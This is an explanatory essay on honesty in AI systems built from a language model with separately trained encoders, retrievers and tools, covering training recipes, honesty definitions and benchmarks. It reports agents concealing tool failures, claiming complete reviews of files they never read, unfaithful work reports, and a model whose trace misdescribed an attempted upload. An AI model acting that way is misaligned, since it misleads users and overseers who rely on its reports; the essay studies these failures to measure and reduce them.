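# Honesty in AI systems built from an aligned language model and separately trained perception, retrieval and tools

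## How a language model is joined to encoders, retrievers and tools

An AI assistant that answers questions about pictures, recordings or documents is usually a composite system, in which several parts, at least some of them trained separately, together produce one answer. The central part is a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers add other parts, such as an image encoder, a speech recogniser or a document search, to supply what the model cannot get from its training. The language model writes the answer that the user reads, which makes it the system's reporter. Developers often give the reporter honesty training, which rewards answers that match the model's own judgement and acknowledge gaps in its knowledge. The other parts normally get no such training, and for some of them it is unclear what it would involve.

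Suppose a user attaches an X-ray of a wrist and asks whether it shows a fracture. The upload fails without a warning, so the language model never receives the scan. The assistant still replies that there is a thin fracture line near the end of the radius, with no displacement, and suggests seeing a doctor. The user cannot tell that anything is wrong, because the reply looks just like one based on a real scan. To judge what went wrong, one has to know what the language model received, which depends on how the engineers joined the parts.

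### Images cross as vectors

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, which is a long list of numbers that the network learned in training. The network uses the sequence of vectors to compute which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the end, and repeats. Engineers can add any other input to the same sequence if they can turn it into vectors of the right length, and most systems that accept images handle them this way.

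*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector, which the paper calls a projector, converts each vector to the length the language model uses. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's question as if they were all words. The encoder and connector together form a perception module, which turns raw input into something the language model can use. In the paper's system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. The encoder came from a different family of models.

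*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a smaller system, a Spanish-language model for cybersecurity that takes an image of 384 by 384 pixels. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 27 by 27 patches and produces 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. The connector converts each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the 729 new vectors replace an image marker in the text.

The encoder mostly loses information that it never learned to keep. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the loss, because the encoder's output holds about 840,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as the pixels did. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason for the loss in CLIP, the encoder inside the widely studied open model LLaVA. CLIP learned by matching pictures from the web to their captions. The captions are short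 and noisy, and the wrong captions usually differ so much from the right one that an encoder can tell them apart without fine detail such as a hairline fracture.

Other losses come from engineering choices. Software may shrink an X-ray that is thousands of pixels wide before the encoder receives it. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. For video, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes averaging the patches of four consecutive frames, which mixes an event that lasts a single frame with the frames around it. Both teams' encoders accept images at varying resolutions, which reduces the need to shrink them.

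This route carries no warning that an image is unreadable. With a fixed grid, the encoder outputs 729 vectors for a sharp X-ray, a blurred one or a black rectangle, and no position in the sequence is reserved for "unreadable". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed template that models of this type receive, in which the developer's instructions are followed by the image patches and then the user's question. A failed upload can be worse than a bad image, because if the application drops the patches and sends the rest, the model receives an ordinary text prompt.

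Some designs feed image information into the language model at other points. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists Flamingo among the models that use cross-attention, in which extra layers inside the language model draw on the image vectors while it processes the text. Qwen3-VL takes an intermediate approach, placing image vectors in the sequence and also adding features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Anyone tracing an error in Qwen3-VL therefore has to check more than one point where image information enters the language model.

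### Retrieved passages cross as text

Suppose the hospital's assistant works from documents instead. The user asks the same question about the wrist, and a retriever looks for relevant text, perhaps the radiologist's written report. Many retrievers split the documents into passages ahead of time and compute a vector for each passage. They then compute a vector for each question, pick the few passages whose vectors are closest to it, and paste their text into the prompt. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation.

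The retriever uses vectors internally but passes only text to the reporter. This makes the system easier to audit, because an auditor can read a log of the prompt to see what information the reporter received, but could not read a log of 729 image vectors.

A retriever loses information when it selects passages. Each passage arrives without the rest of its page, so "no fracture seen" may be missing the heading that ties it to the other wrist or to last year's visit. The retriever usually doesn't pass on its closeness scores either, so the reporter cannot distinguish a near-perfect match from a poor match that ranked first. A retriever set to return five passages will return five even if the collection holds nothing about this patient. Developers can add a cut-off score below which the retriever returns nothing, but they then have to state in the prompt that the search found nothing.

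### Tools return text, including error messages

In a tool-using system, the reporter writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the inputs. Ordinary software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt as text, and the reporter continues from there. A system that repeats this loop many times to reach a goal is an agent. In the wrist example, the request might fetch the scan from the hospital's archive and run a separate fracture detector on it. The result could be a label with a score, or an error code meaning that the file does not exist.

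The reporter gets only what the tool's programmer chose to print. A speech recogniser is a good example. Its transcript of a doctor's dictated note gives one reading of each word and normally drops the tone, the hesitations and the alternatives that scored almost as well. "No fracture" and "new fracture" are one vowel apart. (Sound can also take the vector route. The Gemma 4 models, which El Abd, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, describe, mostly have audio encoders alongside their image encoders.)

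Unlike encoders, tools can return error codes, which is useful because a failure can then reach the reporter as words. But it gets there only if the software in between passes it on. If a programmer catches the error and passes on an empty string, the reporter gets no sign that anything failed. The history of requests is just as easy to lose. In *Kimi K3*, the model card for its model of the same name, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tells programmers to send back the model's complete earlier message at every turn, including tool requests. If a programmer sends back only the visible reply, the record of those requests is lost.

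### The language prior

In the failed upload, the reporter had a question about a wrist scan and the statistical patterns it had learned from many radiology reports, which were enough to continue the text fluently. The language prior is what the language model predicts from text alone, before it uses the image, document or tool result. Lee and colleagues call their language model "the prior" when they examine what it answers without the image.

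The language model's prior can also override the image when one is present. *NoLan* (2026) gives examples of this, and *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, in which a model reports an object that isn't in view because such objects often appear with the ones that are. The prior also supplies the knowledge that the radius is a bone and that bones break in certain typical places, so engineers can't treat it as a defect to remove. However, a reader can't tell from the finished sentence whether, or how much, the image contributed to it.

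### Which parts each stage of training changes

Training adjusts a part's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Engineers can train one part while freezing another, which means keeping its weights fixed. The main question about any training stage is therefore which parts it could change.

The language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its language prior. The encoder is pretrained separately on images and their captions, often by another company. For example, Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 come from rival Chinese developers, but their encoders both start from versions of SigLIP, which Google published.

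Engineers then join the encoder to the language model, and their methods vary a good deal. *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe, which trains the connector alone and then together with the language model. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) adds a final stage that also trains the encoder.

| Recipe | Encoder | Connector | Language model |
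|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA recipe, in *Byte Language Models* | frozen throughout | changes in both stages | frozen, then changes |
| Qwen Team, Qwen3-VL | changes on its own, then frozen, then changes with the rest | changes alone, then with the rest | frozen, then changes |
| Kimi Team, Kimi K2.5 | changes on its own, then with the language model | changes alone for a short stage before joint training | changes on text, then on text and images |
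| Lee and colleagues | frozen throughout | the only part that changes | frozen throughout |

*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage version in which both stages train the system to make the reference text likely. The connector's only feedback comes from how well the language model predicts that text. When the language model could have guessed the text without the connector's output, the connector gets little correction for passing on nothing useful.

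The next stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The last two overlap, since developers often use reinforcement learning to apply the preferences. For Kimi K2.5, the scores come from fixed rules where an answer can be checked, and elsewhere from judge models that rate qualities such as helpfulness and relevance.

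These later stages usually change the language model, often the connector, and the encoder only in some recipes. Lee and colleagues, however, run reinforcement learning on the connector alone. Much of the training material is plain text. The Kimi Team use only text for instruction tuning, and the Qwen Team have a stage in which the language model learns from a stronger model's text-only outputs. Honesty training belongs to these later stages, but one has to check each system to know which components it changes.

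Both teams take precautions against a model that answers from its prior instead of the image. The Kimi Team report that their model sometimes ignored images after text-only tuning, so they then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks that require looking at the image. The Qwen Team remove visual mathematics problems that a text model can solve without the picture. These measures teach the model to use an image when there is one, but it isn't clear that they teach it what to do when the image is missing.

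Retrievers and tools are mostly not trained with the language model. The model learns to use them as they are, and may not even practise on real ones. To teach tool use, the Qwen Team uses models to generate the user's question, the tool's definition and the tool's response, continuing each example until the question counts as solved. This is cheap and teaches the format well, but examples that all end in a solution seem unlikely to include many where the tool fails and the model should say so.

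The Kimi Team's Agent Swarm, in which one model hands subtasks to copies of itself or to smaller models, has a similar split. The team trains only the coordinating model and treats the frozen helpers' outputs as observations of the outside world. It does this because the final answer can be correct even if some helpers failed, or wrong even if some succeeded, so a reward based on that answer is not enough to tell which helpers did their jobs.

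### Models trained on images and text together

Training a single model on everything from the start does not necessarily remove the boundary, because the model can still use a pretrained encoder. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call this kind of training early fusion, as opposed to late fusion, where developers add images to a language model after its text pretraining. They use a pretrained encoder for both, and note that popular open models also use one.

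The label "native multimodal" is therefore a poor guide to how a model is built. The Kimi Team use it for K2.5 and recommend early fusion, but they start joint training from a nearly finished text model and an encoder derived from SigLIP, which is late fusion by Liew and colleagues' definition. Moonshot AI also calls Kimi K3 natively multimodal, but lists a separate vision encoder of 401 million parameters in a model of 2.8 trillion. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 comes closer to being natively multimodal because it has no encoder and takes in raw image patches and raw audio. Even that model becomes part of a composite system when someone connects it to a search engine.

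### Why most internal evidence comes from open models

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these designs the best-known commercial assistants use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, a category that covers its components and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

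Researchers can send images to a closed model and study its replies, but they cannot examine the vectors in between. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) therefore includes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in its tests of behaviour but has to leave closed models out of its analysis of connectors. Chan and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model whose main version has 7 billion parameters, because so many other interpretability studies use it. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means that the literature relies heavily on one old, small design. Lee and colleagues have studied the internals of a model a hundred times larger, which helps address the limitation of size. However, their language model stayed frozen throughout, and they say that most current vision-language models are made by training the encoder and the language model together.

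## Deciding what counts as an honest report

The assistant in the wrist example described a fracture in a scan it never received. Whether that bad report was also dishonest depends on what a tester compares it with: the reporter's own judgment, the record of what the system did, or the facts about the wrist. The same sentence can match one of these and contradict another. This is more likely in a composite system, because one part may hold information that never reaches the reporter.

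### Comparing the report with the reporter's judgment

People usually count as honest if they say what they believe, even when they are wrong. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software by defining an honesty bug, a defect that engineers can test for. An honesty bug is an explicit claim that conflicts with what the model judged true when it made the claim, in a setting that calls for faithful communication. If an agent has several parts, the judgment that counts is that of the reporter, the language model responsible for the claim.

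In their formula, x is the input and context, and y is the output. F(x) is 1 if the setting requires faithful communication and 0 if it doesn't. For a proposition p, such as "all tests passed", jₚ is the reporter's judgment about p at the moment of its final claim. S is a stance, which is 1 for affirming p and 0 for denying it. Then:

HB(x, y, j) = 1 if F(x) = 1 and S(jₚ, p) ≠ S(y, p) for at least one p; otherwise HB(x, y, j) = 0.

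A reporter has an honesty bug if it judges even one proposition one way and states it the other way. The formula covers only propositions on which both the reporter's judgment and its statement are clear, so it leaves out omissions, claims that the report merely implies, and gaps between how sure the reporter is and how sure it sounds. This restriction makes verdicts clearer, but it misses a lot. For example, a reporter that hides a failure by never mentioning it has no honesty bug under this formula.

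Xiao and colleagues also discuss cases that look dishonest but don't count as dishonesty. In the party game Werewolf, a player may claim to be a villager while playing a werewolf, because the game permits deception and F(x) is 0. A model that cites a non-existent paper it judges to be real has made a factual error. A model may also change its mind before answering, as long as the answer matches its latest judgment. Conversely, *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, explicitly instructs its AI judge to count a true statement as a lie if the assistant believed it to be false.

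The difficulty is finding out what jₚ was. Xiao and colleagues consider the best evidence to be the thinking trace, the text a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer. They accept only the original trace, since a provider's summary may leave out the relevant line. Even the original can mislead, and they cite a case reported by the AI company Cohere in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted an external upload although its trace described replying without tools. Testers can also ask the model afterwards what it believed, but the answer may reflect a judgment it formed later.

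When there isn't enough evidence to decide, the verdict is "inconclusive", not a pass. Commercial services often withhold the original trace, so an outsider who tests a service this way should expect many inconclusive verdicts. Xiao and colleagues propose a research programme and report no experiments, so they don't estimate how many.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Many tests that developers have called honesty tests check whether a model gets facts right. A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts while remaining just as willing to say things it believes are false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,500 examples to measure accuracy and honesty separately.

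Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The testers give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to say something false. Separately, they ask about the same proposition in neutral words three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
2. Another language model reads the replies and extracts the answer that each one commits to.
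3. A program compares the answers. Honesty depends on whether the statement under pressure matches the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief matches the known answer.

Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%. A model that answers 9% to every neutral question and also writes 9% under pressure is honest but inaccurate. If a model answers 11.4% when asked neutrally and then writes 5% in a press release, it has lied, even though its neutral answer was accurate.

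Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models are from early 2025, so their individual scores are out of date, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high score for factual knowledge as evidence of honesty.

MASK's honesty score is more lenient than its name suggests. The score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies, and the benchmark doesn't count evasions or inconsistent answers to the neutral questions as lies. A model that always evaded would therefore get a perfect score. A model that invented a different answer each time wouldn't be counted as lying either, because Ren and colleagues would record it as having no belief. Like the honesty-bug definition, MASK excludes omissions.

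A more basic objection is that the belief a model shows in one conversation may not carry over to another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest. They also doubt that some of the answers MASK counts as lies are lies. In one example, the model plays a guard who has to tell the President whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a thriller, starting with "I snap to attention", and writing fiction isn't deceiving the reader.

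After removing the pressure to lie, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. This supports most of the labels but doesn't rule out role-play, since an actor could also admit that their lines were false.

The objection is more serious for composite systems, because the important beliefs are about things like today's scan or the last test run, and the model can't have settled beliefs about those from training. MASK does have a category in which the prompt supplies the facts, and the guard example comes from it. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), this category has no neutral belief questions, since the facts are already in the context. Scoring these cases therefore requires assuming that the model believed what it read, which is often in doubt when it read a retrieved document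 or a tool result.

### Comparing the report with the record of the run

A tester can avoid the question of belief altogether by looking at what the system did. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define what they call agentic upward deception, by analogy with employees who hide failures from their bosses. They write g for the user's goal, τ for the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and R for the final report. The function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when:

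Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since both sides can only be 0 or 1, this holds when the report implies success and the history shows failure. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive or say anything explicitly false. For example, if the user asks for an analysis of a file that won't open, and the agent supplies a confident analysis without mentioning the problem, the report implies a success that didn't happen. An agent may still simulate or make up content if it discloses this. Guo and colleagues tested the definition by giving agents tasks with broken tools and missing files, and the agents often concealed the failure.

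The formula gives one verdict for the whole task, so it could miss an agent that completes the task but invents a step along the way. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) check something narrower: whether agents read the files they were asked to review. Their software uses the tool calls to work out which files the agent or its helpers opened, and counts a file as covered if even one distinctive line from it appeared. An AI judge then sorts the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed a complete review.

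Of 1,140 runs with twelve models, 67.9% were incomplete. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the model claimed the work was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Counting omissions changes which model looks best. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve, but it left the gap out in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions but made explicit false claims in 59%. If both kinds count, Opus 5 ranks first and Grok-4.6 fifth. A buyer who looks only at the rate of explicit falsehoods, the kind of claim the honesty-bug definition covers, could easily pick the wrong system.

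Even with records, judges can disagree about whether a report is honest. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records can support. For example, one agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but nothing in its records showed that the code worked, and it didn't. Counting both kinds of claim, 37.24% of 435 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. Deciding how far a claim may go beyond its evidence takes judgment, and AI judges differ. In *K-Bench* (2026), a set of real scientific requests to agents, 54.4% of runs were marked for overclaiming by at least one of three judges, but only 12.9% by all three. Smyth and colleagues' approach seems better where it is possible, because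 software determines what happened and the AI judge only has to interpret the report.

### Comparing the report with the facts

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argue for checking what AI systems say against the world. They define three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
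- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, because it believes whatever it states, and whatever it believes is true. A system that is only honest can still state something false if it believes it. A system that never says anything meets the definitions of truthful and honest, so a tester also has to check that it answers.

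Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard partly because beliefs are hard to inspect, and a developer could deliberately make them harder to inspect. They also point out that if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. A similar result is much easier to produce in a composite system. An engineer who wants favorable reports can filter out failures before they reach the reporter, which will then honestly give favorable reports.

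The paper compares such a system to a company whose spokesperson believes what she says while other staff know it is false. We might say that the company lied even if she didn't. This leaves open whether a company or a pipeline can hold a judgment, but the user has been told something false either way.

The drawback of this standard is that somebody has to know the truth. It would be unfair to demand that a system never be wrong, so Evans and colleagues target negligent falsehoods, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a falsehood is negligent therefore depends partly on what the system had access to. For a composite system, we have to decide whether that means what the reporter had access to or what any of the parts had access to.

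### One failed test under each standard

Xiao and colleagues illustrate their definition with an agent that runs a set of software tests and reports the result. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program until all 213 of its tests pass. On the last run one test fails, and the log records the failure. A small summarising model then shortens the log to "Test run finished, 212 passed" and sends this to the reporter. The reporter concludes in its trace that the repair worked and writes, "All tests passed."

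A tester who goes by the reporter's judgment finds an honest mistake. The reporter judged that all the tests had passed and reported that, so S is 1 on both sides and there is no honesty bug. A tester who uses Guo and colleagues' definition finds a fault, because the report implies success but the full history contains a failure. A tester who checks the facts also finds a fault, because the sentence is false.

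The record-based verdict depends on using the full log, because nothing in the reporter's prompt alone would contradict the report outright. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by the evidence in the agent's own context, but their measurements pool everything that the agent and its helpers read. Anyone applying a record-based standard to a composite system should state which record they mean. The full log is the right record for deciding whether users can rely on the report, and the prompt for deciding whether the reporter misused the information it had.

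In a variant of this case, there is no summariser and the reporter reads the whole log. It writes in its trace, "One test failed; the suite did not pass," but still reports that all tests passed. The record-based and truthfulness verdicts are the same as before, but there is also an honesty bug. If the provider withholds the trace, the honesty verdict is inconclusive, because the reporter might have missed one line in a long log.

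The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose all 213 tests pass, but the summariser wrongly reports that one failed. The reporter believes the summary but tells the user that everything passed. The statement is true and agrees with the log, so it fails only the judgment-based standard. The case matters even though no harm came of it, because a reporter that behaves this way will say the same thing when a test really has failed.

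Finally, suppose the summariser crashes and returns nothing. In its trace, the reporter notes that no result came back, but it writes "All tests passed" anyway. Most people would call this a bluff, and honesty training is meant to prevent it. The record-based standard handles this case better than the formula for an honesty bug, which doesn't clearly cover it. The reporter has no judgment either way on whether the tests passed, so it has no stance for the claim to contradict. A tester could catch the bluff through a different proposition, such as "I have seen the results", but only if the report states it.

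### Confabulation in patients and in models

If the same crash leaves no sign in the trace that anything is missing, the reporter carries on as if it had a result. This resembles what neurologists call confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives an invented account with no sign that the evidence for it is missing.

Some of the best-known examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw while the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient then pointed to matching cards, choosing a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking hemisphere hadn't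 seen. Asked about the choices, the patient said the chicken went with the claw and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". In a similar test, researchers showed only the right hemisphere a command to stand up. *A little history goes a long way* quotes the patient's explanation for standing: "Oh, I needed to stretch."

The separation in these patients is less complete than in the classic account. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view, even when they can't identify it. The speaking hemisphere may therefore have some sign that it is missing something.

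Anton syndrome is closer to the failed upload. Patients are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but deny it or don't realise it. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects after a stroke and insisted that she could see. When someone asked her about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. Gabriel Anton suggested that the damage cuts the visual areas off from the working speech areas, which then produce a made-up response. Other explanations are that the brain's monitor of visual input is faulty, or that a different visual pathway feeds it false signals.

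The comparison with AI holds for the visible behaviour. In both cases, the part that produces fluent speech continues without the input it needs, and the listener gets a plausible answer with no warning that the input was missing. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, find the similarity in filling gaps and keeping the story coherent. They exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, because a misinformed speaker isn't confabulating.

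Most people who go blind from this kind of brain damage don't deny their blindness, as *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* points out, so losing the input can't be the whole cause of the denial. Missing input doesn't fully explain confabulation in models either. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine vision-language models with blank images. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. A developer can therefore hope to reduce confabulation without making the image pipeline perfect.

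Language models differ from Anton patients in mechanism, and possibly in sincerity. de Boer and colleagues stress that the models predict text and have no episodic memory or conscious self to be mistaken about. A model may also sometimes be aware that visual input is missing, whereas an Anton patient is unaware of being blind. In 28.1% of Hong and Quan's cases, the blank image registered and affected the model, which still invented an answer. That looks more like someone noticing the gap and answering anyway than like Anton syndrome. But an input can affect a network without the network forming anything like the judgment "this image is blank". These cases are therefore suspicious, but they don't establish that the model lied.

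*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that didn't match what had influenced them. The paper argues that language models may do something similar when they explain themselves. If so, asking a reporter why it described a fracture may just produce another invention, and testers should give such answers less weight than a trace from the original run.

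AI researchers also use "confabulation" in other senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which may change when the model is run again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to errors that persist however the model is run. These meanings are nearly opposite, and neither fits the wrist example well. The assistant might report a fracture every time or only sometimes, and the wrist might happen to be broken, but the report would still be invented because it wasn't based on a scan. To identify confabulation of this kind, a tester has to check what reached the reporter.

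The table applies these distinctions to the failed test.

| Kind of report | What reached the reporter | What it writes | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The log with the failure | "All tests passed" | The original trace states that a test failed, and shows no change of mind before the report |
| Confabulation | No test result | "All tests passed" | The prompt contains no result, and neither the trace nor the report mentions the gap |
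| Honest mistake | A summary without the failure | "All tests passed" | The log and the summary differ, and the trace accepts the summary |
| Honest admission | The log with the failure, or no result | "One test failed" or "I received no test result" | The statement matches the prompt and agrees with any judgment in the trace |

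## Finding which parts the honesty training reached

The reporter wrote "All tests passed" because it had read a faulty summary. More honesty training wouldn't have prevented this honest mistake, because the error came from the summariser, which the language model's honesty training doesn't change. Anyone trying to fix a composite system through training needs to know which parts the training can change.

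### Drawing up a training map

A training map is a table with a row for each part of the system. The one below is for an imaginary hospital assistant with a common design. Its developers gave the language model honesty training on text only.

| Part | What its training rewarded | Data | During honesty training | Could an honesty reward change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Matching images to captions | Web images and captions | Frozen | No |
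| Connector | Making the reference text likely | Images with captions or answers | Free to change, but never runs | No |
| Language model | Predicting text, then giving preferred answers | Text, later with images | Changes | Yes |
| Retriever | Ranking the right passage first | Questions and passages | Not involved | No |
| Speech recogniser | Producing the reference transcript | Recordings and transcripts | Not involved | No |
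| Fracture detector | Agreeing with a radiologist's label | Labelled X-rays | Not involved | No |

The connector's row is the easiest to get wrong. Training adjusts each weight according to how it affected the error. If the examples contain no images, the connector doesn't run, so it doesn't affect the error and training leaves it unchanged. A developer could still truthfully say that the connector was free to change. The map therefore needs to record both which parts were frozen and what data passed through each part.

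Retrievers and tools are harder to reach because they return text, and the usual training signal can't pass back through text that software has pasted into a prompt. Engineers can still reward a retriever when the final answer is right, but they have to set that up separately.

The same reasoning applies to published training recipes. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) describes keeping the encoder and connector frozen during reasoning training because this worked better than unfreezing them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an experiment with fine-tuning on images and text, followed by text-only reinforcement learning. An honesty reward added at either stage would have changed only the language model.

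### What the contrastive loss rewards

If honesty training doesn't reach the encoder, the encoder keeps whatever habits its own training gave it. CLIP-style encoders learn from a contrastive loss, which Jing and colleagues write for a single image as:

L = −log [ exp(I·T⁺/β) / Σ exp(I·T/β) ]

Here I is the image's vector and T⁺ is the vector of its own caption. The sum runs over that caption and the wrong captions the image is compared with. I·T is a similarity score, and β is a temperature that sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The full loss averages this term with the corresponding one for matching each caption to its own image.

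Suppose a wrist X-ray has the caption "X-ray of a wrist", and the three wrong captions describe a dog, a beach and a car. If the right caption scores 8 after division by β and each wrong one scores 3, the loss is log(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or about 0.02. Training on this example would barely change the encoder, even if its output omits a fracture.

Now suppose the right caption is "X-ray of a wrist, no fracture" and one of the wrong ones is "X-ray of a wrist, hairline fracture". An encoder that scores both at 8 has a loss of about 0.70. Training now pushes the encoder to keep information about whether there is a fracture, but only because the comparison happened to include a near-miss caption. Jing and colleagues deliberately created near misses by using GPT-4 to add objects to captions or remove them, and found that retraining CLIP on these captions reduced hallucination. In their tests, the original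 CLIP picked the right description of an object's attributes only 62% of the time.

The loss doesn't reward expressing doubt either. Every training image has a correct caption, so the encoder never trains on an image for which the correct response is "none of these". An ambiguous image may give several captions similar scores, which is a kind of doubt, but those scores don't reach the reporter because the connector receives only the patch vectors. SigLIP, the starting point for the encoders in Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, scores each image–caption pair separately instead of making captions compete, but its training also rewards only correct matching.

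Developers train many retrievers with the same loss, with a question in place of the image and the passage that answers it in place of the caption. The loss rewards ranking that passage above the others but not finding every relevant passage, and the training normally includes no questions that should return no passages.

### Why later training can't restore a lost detail

Suppose two X-rays, one with a hairline fracture and one without, produce exactly the same encoding. The connector and language model work from that encoding and the user's question, so they must treat the two scans identically. The general form of this point is the data processing inequality. If an answer Y depends on an image X only through an encoding Z, then:

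I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between image and answer, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. Better training of the language model can't make the answer carry more information about the image than the encoding does.

The inequality limits the reporter less if information about the scan can also reach it by another route. For example, the prompt could include a radiologist's written report that mentions the fracture the encoder lost. Real encoders also rarely give two different scans exactly the same vectors, and even a tiny difference is information that a better-trained connector or language model might learn to use. The limit applies to details that are completely lost, and measurement is needed to determine whether a detail is lost.

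Suppose 70% of the X-rays with a certain encoding show no fracture and 30% show one. A reporter that always outputs "no fracture" is wrong 30% of the time, and mixing its answers would make it wrong more often. If it outputs "no fracture" with probability p, it is right with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. Matching the real proportions, with p = 0.7, would lower its accuracy from 70% to 58%.

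An honest reporter says "probably no fracture, about 70%". Its best guess is still wrong for 30% of these patients, but the stated uncertainty gives the doctor a reason to order another scan. Honesty training can improve the stated confidence, but it can't identify which patients have the fracture.

*RL-ARC* (2026) describes a reward that encourages this behaviour, combining a reward for correct answers with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the reporter says "no fracture" with confidence c, its expected penalty is:

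0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²

This is lowest at c = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.7 whatever confidence the reporter stated, so it gives no reason to admit doubt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training on correctness alone makes models over-confident in their wrong answers. They also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when combined in one objective, and they get better results in mathematics and coding by separating them. In the X-ray example both goals favour "no fracture", but a combined reward may not always produce the right confidence.

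### What the grader has to check

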